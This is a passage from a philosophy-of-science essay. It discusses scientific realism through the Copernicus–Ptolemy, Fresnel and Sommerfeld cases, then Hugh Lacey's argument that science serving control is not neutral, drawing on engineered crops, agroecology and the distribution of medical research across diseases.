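| Longitude of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn | 148 | 30 | 116 |
| Longitude of the Sun, Mercury and Venus | 135 | 84 | 46 |
| Longitude of the Moon | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Latitude of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn | 132 | 84 | 46 |
| Latitude of the Moon, Mercury and Venus | 66 | 34 | 30 |

The essay concludes that Copernicus's predictions were better on balance and that astronomers had a purely observational reason to prefer his system. The totals are much closer than this suggests, at 248 to 240 with 11 ties. But when Copernicus's prediction of Saturn's longitude was more accurate, it was typically closer by 2°, whereas Ptolemy's typical advantage was a twentieth of a degree. Both systems failed badly on Mars in August 1593, when Ptolemy's prediction was almost 5° ahead of the planet and Copernicus's was about 4.5° behind. Predictions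 became consistently good only when Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses.

Copernicus was right that the Earth moves, but this improved predictions only modestly and unevenly. Tycho kept the Earth still, with the Sun going round it and the other planets going round the Sun. This arrangement leaves each planet's position relative to the Earth, P − E, unchanged, so no record of the planets' directions could decide between him and Copernicus. More recently, neural networks similarly predicted orbits by fitting ellipses to past positions, without calculating the Sun's pull.

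Both kinds of realist can explain Ptolemy's success. The relation P − E survived, and the claim that the Earth stands still wasn't needed to predict directions. Musgrave could add that Ptolemy had fitted his circles to earlier observations, so their success was never very surprising. But Laudan's objection has some force here. Someone in 1500 who believed only the parts of Ptolemy's theory needed for its predictions would have had no opinion on whether the Earth moves. They also wouldn't have known how far away Mars is, which you need to know to send a spacecraft there but not to point a telescope at it.

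### Fresnel's bright spot

In 1818 the French engineer Augustin Fresnel entered a competition at the Academy of Sciences in Paris with a theory that light consists of waves in the ether. One of the judges, Siméon-Denis Poisson, favoured the rival theory that light consists of particles. He calculated that, if Fresnel was right, the centre of a round disc's shadow should be as bright as if the disc were not there. According to Physics World, Poisson took this to be a fatal flaw in Fresnel's theory. Another judge, François Arago, tried the experiment and saw the bright spot. Some historians think later writers exaggerated how many judges the result converted, according to the Académie des sciences.

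Fresnel gave a short explanation of the spot himself, which Leconte reconstructs in *Predictive success, partial truth and skeptical realism*. Imagine dividing the wave that passes the disc into rings, each of which sends light to the centre of the shadow half a wave out of step with its neighbours. If their contributions are a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, counting outwards from the edge of the disc, the total is

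a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄ + … = a₁/2 + (a₁/2 − a₂ + a₃/2) + (a₃/2 − a₄ + a₅/2) + …

Neighbouring rings contribute almost equally, so every bracket is close to zero. The most distant rings contribute almost nothing because their light arrives at a steep slant. This leaves half the contribution of the innermost ring. Without the disc, the same sum would start from a ring at the centre and leave half of that ring's contribution, which is nearly the same amount.

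Nobody had used the spot to build the theory, so predicting it is the kind of success Musgrave has in mind. But physicists gave up the ether in the early twentieth century. Laudan adds that ether theories were more successful in the nineteenth century than atomic theories, although atoms exist and the ether doesn't. James Clerk Maxwell, who produced the modern equations of electricity and magnetism, even thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics.

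Fresnel's case was also Poincaré's main example of surviving structure. Fresnel had derived equations for how much light a surface reflects. When light falls straight onto glass with a refractive index n of 1.5, the reflected share is

((n − 1)/(n + 1))² = (0.5/2.5)² = 0.04

Maxwell's theory gives the same 4 per cent, but it describes light as a changing electromagnetic field, whereas Fresnel described it as the motion of ether particles. John Worrall defended a similar optimism against Laudan in *How to Remain (Reasonably) Optimistic*.

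Leconte shows that it's harder than it looks to identify which parts of a theory produce its successful predictions. In Fresnel's explanation of the bright spot, the brightness of light depends on the square of the speed of the ether's particles. Poisson instead used integrals from Fresnel's main paper, which require only the size of the wave and not what is waving. On Psillos's test, a part of a theory is indispensable to a prediction if the other parts can't yield the prediction alone and no reasonable substitute would do. Neither the ether's particles nor the integrals pass this test, because Poisson's calculation doesn't use the particles and Fresnel's explanation doesn't use the integrals, even though the integrals are the equations that survived. Both derivations also rely on simplifications, such as a perfectly round disc and a wave that extends to infinity. Leconte concludes that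 we may know that a successful theory is partly true without being able to tell which parts are true.

That conclusion is too pessimistic about this case. Both derivations treat light as spreading in waves that strengthen or cancel one another where they meet, and physicists still accept this. The simplifications are less worrying than Leconte suggests, because a physicist can use them without believing them, and ignoring the far edge of the wave is reasonable if it contributes very little. But his argument does show that we may not be able to credit a successful prediction to one particular set of equations. It also supports a physicist in the 1820s who believed in the waves more firmly than in the ether, although this caution would have been difficult to practise when hardly anyone could imagine a wave without a medium.

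### Sommerfeld's formula

Hydrogen gives out light only at particular frequencies. Niels Bohr explained this in 1913 by proposing that hydrogen's one electron circles the nucleus only in certain orbits and emits light when it jumps between them. Closer measurement shows that some of the frequencies are groups of slightly different ones, known as the fine structure. The German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld accounted for these groups in 1916 using elliptical orbits and Einstein's theory of relativity.

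He described each orbit with two whole numbers, n_φ for its motion round the nucleus and n_r for its motion towards and away from it. Without relativity, the energy depends only on the sum of the two, so a circle and an ellipse with the same sum have the same energy. With relativity, the electron's mass increases as it speeds up near the nucleus. The ellipse then slowly turns, tracing a rosette, and its energy changes slightly. Sommerfeld's formula, which Vickers (2018), in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism*, examines in detail, becomes for hydrogen

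E = mc² [1 + α² / (n_r + √(n_φ² − α²))²]^(−1/2)

Here m is the electron's rest mass, c is the speed of light, and α is a constant of about 1/137. When n_φ and n_r add up to 2, the orbit can be a circle (n_φ = 2, n_r = 0) or an ellipse (n_φ = 1, n_r = 1). Freeing the electron from either orbit takes about 3.4 electronvolts, and under the formula the two energies differ by only 0.000045 electronvolts, or one part in 75,000.

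In 1928, Paul Dirac's relativistic quantum theory led to exactly the same formula. But in quantum theory electrons don't travel along orbits. Physicists now attribute the fine structure to the electron's spin, a property that Sommerfeld's theory doesn't include. The physicist Ralph Kronig called the agreement "perhaps the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics", and others have called it a miracle, the word Putnam uses in his argument.

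The formula's success was not quite complete. It gives the permitted energies, but predicting the light also requires a rule for which jumps between them occur. Vickers reports the historian Helge Kragh's finding that physicists considered six versions of the theory between 1916 and 1926, with different rules, and that none matched the observations perfectly. The wider theory also had trouble when the atom had a second electron, as in ordinary helium, or when experimenters applied a magnetic field.

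Many physicists think two of Sommerfeld's errors happened to cancel. Stefan Keppeler supported this with a calculation in a framework halfway between classical and quantum mechanics, where the correct conditions on the orbits add a half to Sommerfeld's whole numbers. Adding only the half gives the wrong fine structure, but also including spin restores the whole numbers and the right formula.

In an earlier paper, *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, Vickers thought the truth of Sommerfeld's assumptions almost certainly could not explain this success, but he has since changed his mind. He begins with the simpler theory without relativity, where one can test directly whether errors cancel. Adding a half to each of the two quantum numbers raises their sum by 1 and leaves the list of permitted energies unchanged. The equations of quantum mechanics turn into classical ones if we drop a single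 term, and that term makes no difference to these energies either. Since neither omission affected the energies, no errors cancelled.

Vickers argues that, once relativity is included, the turning of Sommerfeld's ellipses plays the same role as spin in Dirac's theory. Both effects followed from making the mechanics relativistic, so neither physicist put his in by hand. The physicist Lawrence Biedenharn had shown that viewing the atom from a rotating frame makes the turning disappear, and that a parallel step in Dirac's theory removes the spin. Vickers answers Keppeler that nobody can take the spin out of Dirac's full theory to see what difference it makes, so the halfway framework is a poor guide to what spin does there.

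Biedenharn's parallel makes it hard to believe that Sommerfeld's success was pure luck. But the similarity between the two theories is very abstract, and Sommerfeld's own picture of the atom was wrong. Vickers accepts that in 1916 the success should have increased physicists' confidence even in the orbits, though by much less than their confidence in the mathematics. He also points out that several different sets of assumptions lead to the right energies, which makes the success weaker evidence for any one of them. In the same way, the afternoon tide would have been weaker evidence for the fisherman's table if wrong tables often matched it.

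### How philosophers chose the cases

Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, objects that realists use today's theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts produced its success, so the two answers are almost bound to match. Psillos replies that we can work out what produced a prediction by studying its derivation, without asking what happened to the theory later. The bright spot partly supports Psillos, since a physicist in 1819 could have seen that Poisson's calculation didn't depend on what the waves were made of. Sommerfeld's formula supports Stanford, because Vickers could identify the shared structure only with the help of Dirac's theory.

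Laudan's opponents also looked for cases, but for different purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that many of his examples, such as the theory that four bodily fluids govern health, had far weaker evidence than modern theories do. Timothy Lyons and Vickers later compiled lists of 13 and 20 cases with more impressive predictions. Most of Vickers's cases come from physics and astronomy, where theories often describe things nobody can observe directly. One can also choose cases to support optimism. In 1895 the physiologist Charles Richet recalled two chemists who were almost certain in 1823 that nobody would ever isolate the colouring matter of blood. Others isolated it within forty years.

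A list of failures doesn't show how common failure is. If 20 of 1,000 theories that made impressive predictions were false, success would be an excellent sign of truth, but if the total were only 40, half of the successful theories would be false. Laudan gave his ratio of six to one without a count. An essay published by the Oxford Philosophical Society (2021) reports a count in which 29 past theories were still accepted, 6 had been abandoned and 5 were in dispute. That is far from Laudan's ratio, but any count depends on what qualifies as a single theory and how successful it had to be.

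Fresnel's ether alone refutes the claim that a successful theory must be true as a whole. It doesn't refute the more cautious claim that successful theories usually get something important right, as the theories in all three cases did. Bas van Fraassen can accept the three cases because his constructive empiricism never required belief in the ether or the orbits. A fairer test for realists would avoid hindsight. They could write down now which parts of today's theories they think produce the successful predictions, and later philosophers could check how many of those parts had survived.

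## Studies of research practice: whether knowledge made for control serves all ends

Even if every part of today's theories survives, scientists will have answered only the questions that someone chose to ask. A navy that pays for a survey of the coast will probably get accurate depths for the channels its ships use, and very few for the creeks where people gather shellfish. The chart may be right in every figure and still serve the navy much better than the shellfish gatherers. Some critics of science mean this when they say that science aimed at control isn't neutral between ends, even when its results are true.

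### Horkheimer, Habermas and Russell

In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), Max Horkheimer wrote that philosophers such as Plato had expected people to use reason to work out which ends were worth having. In modern societies, he argued, people call an action reasonable only if it is a good means to an end they already have, so they have lost any rational way to criticise the end. Expected utility theory fits his description, since it takes an agent's utilities as given. Even if he is right that this kind of reasoning leaves out the choice of ends, it doesn't follow that what people discover with it is useful only to some people.

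Jürgen Habermas, a younger German philosopher of the same school, connected the complaint to the content of science. In *Knowledge and Human Interests* (1968), he argued that the natural sciences rest on a technical interest in predicting and controlling things. He thought that history and the study of texts rest on an interest in understanding one another, and that critical inquiries such as psychoanalysis rest on an interest in freeing people from constraints they haven't recognised. He meant interests built into the method of inquiry, not scientists' personal motives. An experimenter changes one thing, watches what follows and states a law of the form "if x happens, y follows". Anyone who can bring about x can then use the law to produce y, even if the experimenter never wanted to.

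Bertrand Russell distinguished two motives for seeking to know a thing, love of it and desire for power over it, in the last chapter of a 1931 book quoted in The Marginalian's *Bertrand Russell on the Two Types of Knowledge* (2017). He wrote that the early Greek philosophers loved the stars and the sea, but that as science developed, the desire for power gradually took over because it succeeded, and "the tyrant over nature has been rewarded". Russell feared people who wanted power for its own sake, but he didn't blame power itself or knowledge, which he thought good without exception.

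In *The Scientific Outlook* (1931), Russell imagines a world governed by experts, where research is "much more technical than fundamental". The elderly heads of departments think they already know the fundamentals, young researchers hide ideas that might upset them, and progress slows. If he was right, a society that wanted only control from science would eventually get less control. But he was guessing about the future, and he offered no evidence about how scientists of his own time chose their questions.

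### Lacey's three ideals

Hugh Lacey, a philosopher who taught for thirty years at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, has worked out the charge against science in much more detail. People often say that science is free of values. Lacey (2007), in *On the Aims and Responsibilities of Science*, separates three ideals that this could refer to:

- Impartiality: scientists accept a hypothesis only after rigorous testing, and only if the evidence supports it well by standards such as accuracy and explanatory power, which don't reflect anyone's ethical or social values.
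- Autonomy: scientists settle their own methods without outside interference, and no particular set of values shapes the priorities of research as a whole.
- Neutrality: scientific results, taken as a whole, don't favour some ethical or social outlooks over others, either through what they imply or through what happens when people apply them.

Lacey thinks scientists should be impartial and often are. But he told Darlei Dall'Agnol in *Philosophy of Science and Ethics* (2003) that science is not neutral, because the knowledge now available is especially useful to people who value controlling nature. Caruana (2005), in *Review of Hugh Lacey, Is Science Value Free?*, reads him as concluding that neutrality can be sustained and only autonomy can't. The two accounts are compatible if neutrality is a goal that science has yet to reach. Chau (2015), in *Far from Value-Free*, interprets Lacey this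 way and explains that, in Lacey's view, scientists would come closer to neutrality by letting a wider range of values guide which questions they choose.

A theory of how genes work contains no words for good or bad, so it can't imply that anything is good or bad. Lacey points out that the theory's results may still serve some people much better than others. Suppose a ministry has money for ten agricultural studies. Each study of a new seed will be worth 10 a year to an estate owner and 1 to a smallholder. Each study of mixed planting will be worth 2 to the estate owner and 6 to the smallholder.

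| Studies the ministry pays for | Value to estate owner | Value to smallholder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 on seed | 100 | 10 |
| 3 on seed, 7 on mixed planting | 44 | 45 |
| 10 on mixed planting | 20 | 60 |

Each of these studies helps both farmers, so each result is portable. But neutrality is a property of the whole stock of knowledge, and only the middle row is close to neutral. The ministry has to decide whom to help, just as the harbour had to choose which of two accurate tide tables to print. I. J. Good's theorem about free information doesn't guarantee that the ministry will pay for the studies the smallholder needs.

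### Choosing what to study

Scientists who aim to understand the world better must still decide which kinds of theory to consider and which data to collect. Lacey (1999), in *Values and the Conduct of Science*, calls this decision a strategy. He thinks most modern scientists use "materialist" strategies, which he later renamed "decontextualizing". They consider only theories that explain things by their underlying structures, processes, interactions and laws, and they look mainly for measurable data. These theories leave out the place things have in people's lives and societies, and often in their natural surroundings.

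Lacey allows social values to influence the choice of research strategy. A researcher may study seeds to help a company or to preserve wild plants. But once she has several theories to compare, only the evidence should decide between them. Vacura (2018), in *Lacey's Concept of Value-Free Science*, formally states the rule that scientists should accept a theory only if it meets the most rigorous available standards to a high degree and does so better than any rival, including rivals from other strategies.

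Vacura notes that philosophers disagree about what those standards are. He credits Hilary Putnam with a list that includes instrumental efficacy, meaning how well a theory helps people get things done. If instrumental efficacy is one of the standards, a preference for control influences which theories scientists accept as well as which they investigate. Lacey's list, in his conversation with Dall'Agnol, contains fit with the data, explanatory power, perhaps predictive power, and consistency with other well-supported theories.

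The American philosopher Helen Longino doubts that anyone can separate the two kinds of value, since feminist values, for example, can also be good guides to theories. Chau answers that a value can help scientists find better theories without being a reason to accept one. A political movement might demand that doctors include women in drug trials, and this might lead to much better data, but scientists would still have to judge from the data whether the drug works.

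Lacey then asks why materialist strategies are so dominant. In the abstract of *Scientific Understanding And The Control Of Nature* (1999), he attributes this to an "elective affinity" between the strategies and a particular way of valuing control. Everyone who farms, cooks or builds a house wants some control over nature, but Lacey finds modern societies distinctive because their people value control independently of other social values and want to extend it to more and more of life. They also look for a technological solution to most problems, and presume that a new technology is legitimate until someone shows otherwise. People with these values pay for research into underlying mechanisms. That research produces new ways to control things, which strengthens the values.

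He adds that this outlook depends on assumptions that people could test, for instance that new technology benefits human beings in general, that it can repair the damage it causes, and that no other way of organising society is realistic. But research into mechanisms barely addresses them. To find out whether a technology has a good alternative, someone has to develop the alternative and see how well it works.

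The affinity is less convincing as an explanation of science as a whole. Astronomers use atomic structure and physical law to explain the light of distant stars, though nobody will ever control those stars. A simpler explanation is that scientists keep using these strategies because they keep getting well-supported answers from them. Lacey calls the strategies extraordinarily fruitful and accepts that scientists may have good reasons to use them in particular inquiries that have little to do with control. His account does better at explaining why some practical questions attract much more money than others.

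### Engineered seeds and agroecology

Lacey's main example compares two kinds of agricultural research. Biotechnologists alter the genes of crops, for instance to make them survive a weedkiller. Agroecologists study farms as natural and social systems.

| | Biotechnology | Agroecology |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How can we get the largest harvest under conditions that farmers can reproduce widely? | How can we grow food so that everyone in the region eats well, local people have more say, and the land stays healthy? |
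| What researchers study | The plant's genes and molecules, and the effects of changing them | The whole farm, including its soil, its other species and the people who depend on it |
| Data | Measurements from experiments | Harvests, soil fertility, variety of species, and the diet and well-being of the community |
| Main omissions | Who owns the seed, and what it does to small farmers and to food supplies | Few in principle, since agroecologists can borrow from molecular biology |

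The answers to both questions depend on evidence, but experiments on a plant's genes can't answer the second, because the researchers who run them don't record what people in the region eat.

An engineered seed is also property. Lacey's *Reflections on science and technoscience* (2012) argues that intellectual property rights often keep such seeds from being much use to the poor. A biologist could know everything about a seed's genome without learning this. In southern Brazil, small farmers who resisted engineered seeds mainly wanted to keep their right to save and exchange seed. *Hungry for innovation*, by Quist, Heinemann and colleagues, describes engineered crops as well suited to farms that grow a single crop and buy large amounts of supplies. Agroecology, by contrast, is meant to feed the farmers and their neighbours first, although the farmers may also sell what they grow.

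Lacey also told Dall'Agnol that biotechnology was unlikely to increase food production and might reduce it, but later evidence contradicts him. Klümper and Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that farmers who adopted engineered crops had 22 per cent higher yields and 68 per cent higher profits on average, and used 37 per cent less pesticide. The gains in yield and profit were larger in developing countries than in rich ones. So biotechnology research has served many farmers with little power.

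Those averages describe farmers who adopted the crops. A farmer who can't afford the seed may lose income when others use it. Suppose larger harvests lower the price of a sack of maize from 10 to 8. A smallholder without the seed who sells 20 sacks a year would earn 40 less, even though every claim about the seed is true and he is free to read the research.

Lacey's other example is a solution that doesn't rely on engineered seed. In the 1990s, a fungus was destroying rice over a large region of China. Wind spreads the fungus, so Zhu and colleagues had farmers plant rows of a resistant variety as a barrier between rows of a vulnerable one. Within two years the fungus had almost disappeared. Harvests were much larger, and farmers used far less fungicide. When *Nature* published the study in 2000, a commentator asked whether farmers so rarely mixed varieties because the method was "just too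 simple".

The trial supports Lacey's claim that researchers can overlook good questions. It gives less support to his claim that answering them takes a different kind of science, because the researchers measured disease and harvests as any plant scientist might, and they controlled the fungus very effectively. The two approaches differ mainly in what control is used for, and Lacey himself says that agroecologists subordinate control to other values without giving it up.

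### What "no evidence of harm" is worth

Lacey (2020), in *A View of Scientific Methodology as a Source of Ignorance*, argues that the evidence doesn't support two claims that defenders of engineered crops often make: that the crops carry no serious risk that regulation can't manage, and that the world has no other way to feed itself. The bioethicist David Magnus thinks campaigners against the crops exaggerate scientific uncertainty. Philip Kitcher accuses opponents of dismissing good studies because companies profit from them. He also says opposition is largely European, and that many people who speak for the world's poor are impatient with it. Lacey replies that the opponents he works with belong to rural movements in countries such as Brazil, and that they want regulators to consider more scientific evidence.

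A biased choice of questions leaves the true answers true, and Lacey agrees. But it can make a summary of those answers misleading. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 that a crop does a certain kind of harm. Researchers carry out a study that would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the harm if it existed and would never report it falsely. They find nothing. The new credence should be

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 0.024

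If the study had a 10 per cent chance of detecting the harm, the credence should fall only to 0.18. After either study, people can truthfully say that there is no evidence of harm. A person who finds this equally reassuring in both cases has made an error about evidence, whatever they want from farming.

Lacey's argument is therefore stronger for social harms, such as small farmers losing their land, than for harms to health. A laboratory test of food from engineered crops cannot detect the loss of land. The United States National Academies reviewed the research on health in 2016 and found no evidence that this food was riskier than other food. They considered many kinds of data, including records of disease in whole populations, so they had a fair chance of finding a serious danger.

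Whether a crop is safe enough to plant depends on what is at stake, even when the credence that it is harmful is accurate. Suppose two villages both have a credence of 0.024 that a crop is harmful, and each will gain 10 from planting it if it is harmless. If it is harmful, the first village will lose 300 and the second, which has no other food, will lose 1,000. Planting has an expected value of 2.6 for the first village and −14.2 for the second. Lacey calls the decision to act on a claim "endorsing" it, and accepts that this decision depends on values. Chau uses this distinction to answer Heather Douglas, a philosopher who argues that the amount of evidence scientists should demand depends on what would happen if they were wrong. The villages need different amounts of evidence before they plant, but they can share an estimate of the risk.

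### Which diseases researchers study

Seeds are a single example that Lacey chose. Medicine allows a broader check, because researchers can compare the number of papers about each disease with the harm it does. They usually measure this harm, called the disease burden, in years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death.

In the 1990s, the Global Forum for Health Research popularised the claim that only 10 per cent of health research money went to the diseases responsible for 90 per cent of the burden. Researchers have disputed the figures but mostly accept that the mismatch is large. According to *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research* (2014), the worldwide burden of different diseases in 2004 explained none of the distribution of research papers the following year. A likely reason, given in *Exploring why global health needs are unmet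 by research efforts* (2020), is that rich countries produced close to 80 per cent of the publications but had only 16 per cent of the world's people and 10 per cent of the disease burden. The poorest countries produced 0.6 per cent of the publications.

The largest recent study, *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025), used a language model to help match 8.6 million papers from 1999 to 2021 with 16 groups of diseases. Cancer and neurological disorders had a larger share of the papers than of the disease burden, while heart disease, respiratory infections and disorders of mothers and newborn babies had a smaller share. The mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (which is zero when the two sets of shares are the same), fell by about half between 1999 and 2019.

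The mismatch fell because the disease burden changed, not because researchers responded to need. When Schmallenbach and colleagues recalculated it with the shares of research held at their 1999 levels, it fell by almost exactly as much. When they instead kept the disease burden fixed and let research change, it didn't fall at all. For example, if 80 per cent of papers are about cancer and 20 per cent about infections, while each causes half of the burden, the gap is 30 percentage points. If infections then decline to 35 per cent of the burden, the gap shrinks to 15 points, though no researcher has changed subject. Something like this happened in reality as infectious diseases declined. Schmallenbach and colleagues expect the mismatch to grow by about half between 2021 and 2050 if present trends continue, and to grow faster if the United States stops funding research led from other countries.

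*Medical research responds better to disease burden and health shocks* reports a different trend, in which research within each country has become more than twice as responsive to disease since 1990. Both findings could be correct. If a country that publishes 1 per cent of the world's papers moves half of its research to malaria, that research may fit its own needs far better, but malaria's share of the world's papers will rise by only half a percentage point. Schmallenbach and colleagues also found that sub-Saharan Africa had shifted its research towards the infections and other conditions that harm it most. The study of national trends attributes nearly 40 per cent of the improvement in poorer countries to charity-funded research, and finds that companies concentrated on profitable chronic diseases.

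This is good evidence that the stock of medical knowledge isn't neutral. The measure is imperfect, since a disease that doctors can already cure cheaply may need no more papers, even if many people still die of it. The mismatch mostly reflects whose diseases get attention, rather than a preference for control over truth, since people who study cancer and people who study malaria both hope to control a disease. Basic research matched the burden of disease no more closely than applied research did, which suggests that moving money from applied to basic research wouldn't be enough to correct the imbalance.

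### Uses that nobody planned

Knowledge is often useful for purposes its makers never considered. In *The Scientific Outlook*, Russell quotes a 1930 *Nature* article's observation that even the most speculative research often leads to outstanding practical results. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a use in war for number theory. By the late 1970s, cryptographers had used it to build codes that now protect armies, banks and political dissidents.

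Knowledge made for control can also help people who want to restrain that control. After the Second World War, American military agencies paid for research on how infrared radiation passes through the air, partly to help them detect aircraft and guide missiles. The physicist Gilbert Plass drew on this kind of research in 1956 when he calculated that carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil would warm the Earth. Environmentalists now use the same physics to argue against burning these fuels.

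Lacey expects that people with any workable set of values will find some use for the results of materialist research. The rural movements he supports have adopted some biotechnology, though not engineered crops. Conversely, Levidow et al. (2014) point out that agroecological research can conform to the dominant farming system instead of helping to transform it. For example, a company with a thousand hectares of rice could plant alternate rows to save money on fungicide.

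These examples are strong evidence that a single result can serve different goals, even those of opponents. They are much weaker evidence about research as a whole, because we remember the results that found a surprising use and have no list of the questions nobody asked. The people who benefit from unplanned uses also tend to be those with the money and training to develop them. Heart disease has become a much larger share of the disease burden in Central and Southern Asia, while it has declined in North America and Europe. Doctors in Delhi can use decades of research that was meant for other patients, but they will need new studies if their patients' diets or other illnesses change how well a treatment works. Schmallenbach and colleagues found that research on heart disease in the region had grown much more slowly than the disease.

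### Whether science has an interest in control built in

If Habermas was right, even a hydrographer who loves the sea produces knowledge in a form that suits people who want to control the sea. The British philosopher Russell Keat objected that Habermas took his view of natural science from the positivists, who thought that scientists look for laws that let them predict and produce events. Many scientists also want to know what things are made of and how they came to be. Some of what they discover, such as that a dinosaur had feathers, doesn't show anyone how to produce anything.

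Habermas can answer that the palaeontologist relies on chemistry and physics, which consist of statements about what follows from what. But any accurate description of causes will contain such statements. If the Moon raises the tides, then the tides would change if something moved the Moon, whether or not anyone wants to move it. Control is possible because of the causes themselves and our ability to act on them, so its possibility isn't a sign that an interest in control shaped the description.

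Habermas also weakened the claim in a 1973 postscript. He still thought technical interests helped to shape the experience that gives a statement its subject, but he treated the statement's truth as a separate question, which people have to settle by argument. On that account, a result from research with a technical interest can be true for everyone, much as Lacey says about impartiality.

The direction of research is weaker evidence of researchers' motives than critics often assume. Schmallenbach and colleagues mention two common explanations of why medical researchers rarely change subject. Switching takes a lot of effort, and scientists spend so many years training for one field that they can't easily get money to work in another. Neither explanation involves a desire for power. When COVID-19 arrived and money became available, respiratory infections and tuberculosis rose from 3 per cent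 of papers on disease in 2019 to at least 12 per cent in each of the next two years. Some researchers must have worked on COVID-19 to stop it, some out of curiosity and others because they needed a grant.

Russell later separated people who make discoveries from those who use them. In *Religion and Science* (1935), he wrote that practical experts, and even more the governments and large firms that employ them, acquire a sense of limitless power and enjoy manipulating even human beings. He called this "the very reverse of the scientific temper", though he admitted science had helped promote it. A geneticist may study rice because she finds the plant beautiful, while her employer plans to sell the seed to whoever will pay most. The employer's plan can determine which rice she studies and who can afford the seed, but it isn't evidence that she wanted power.
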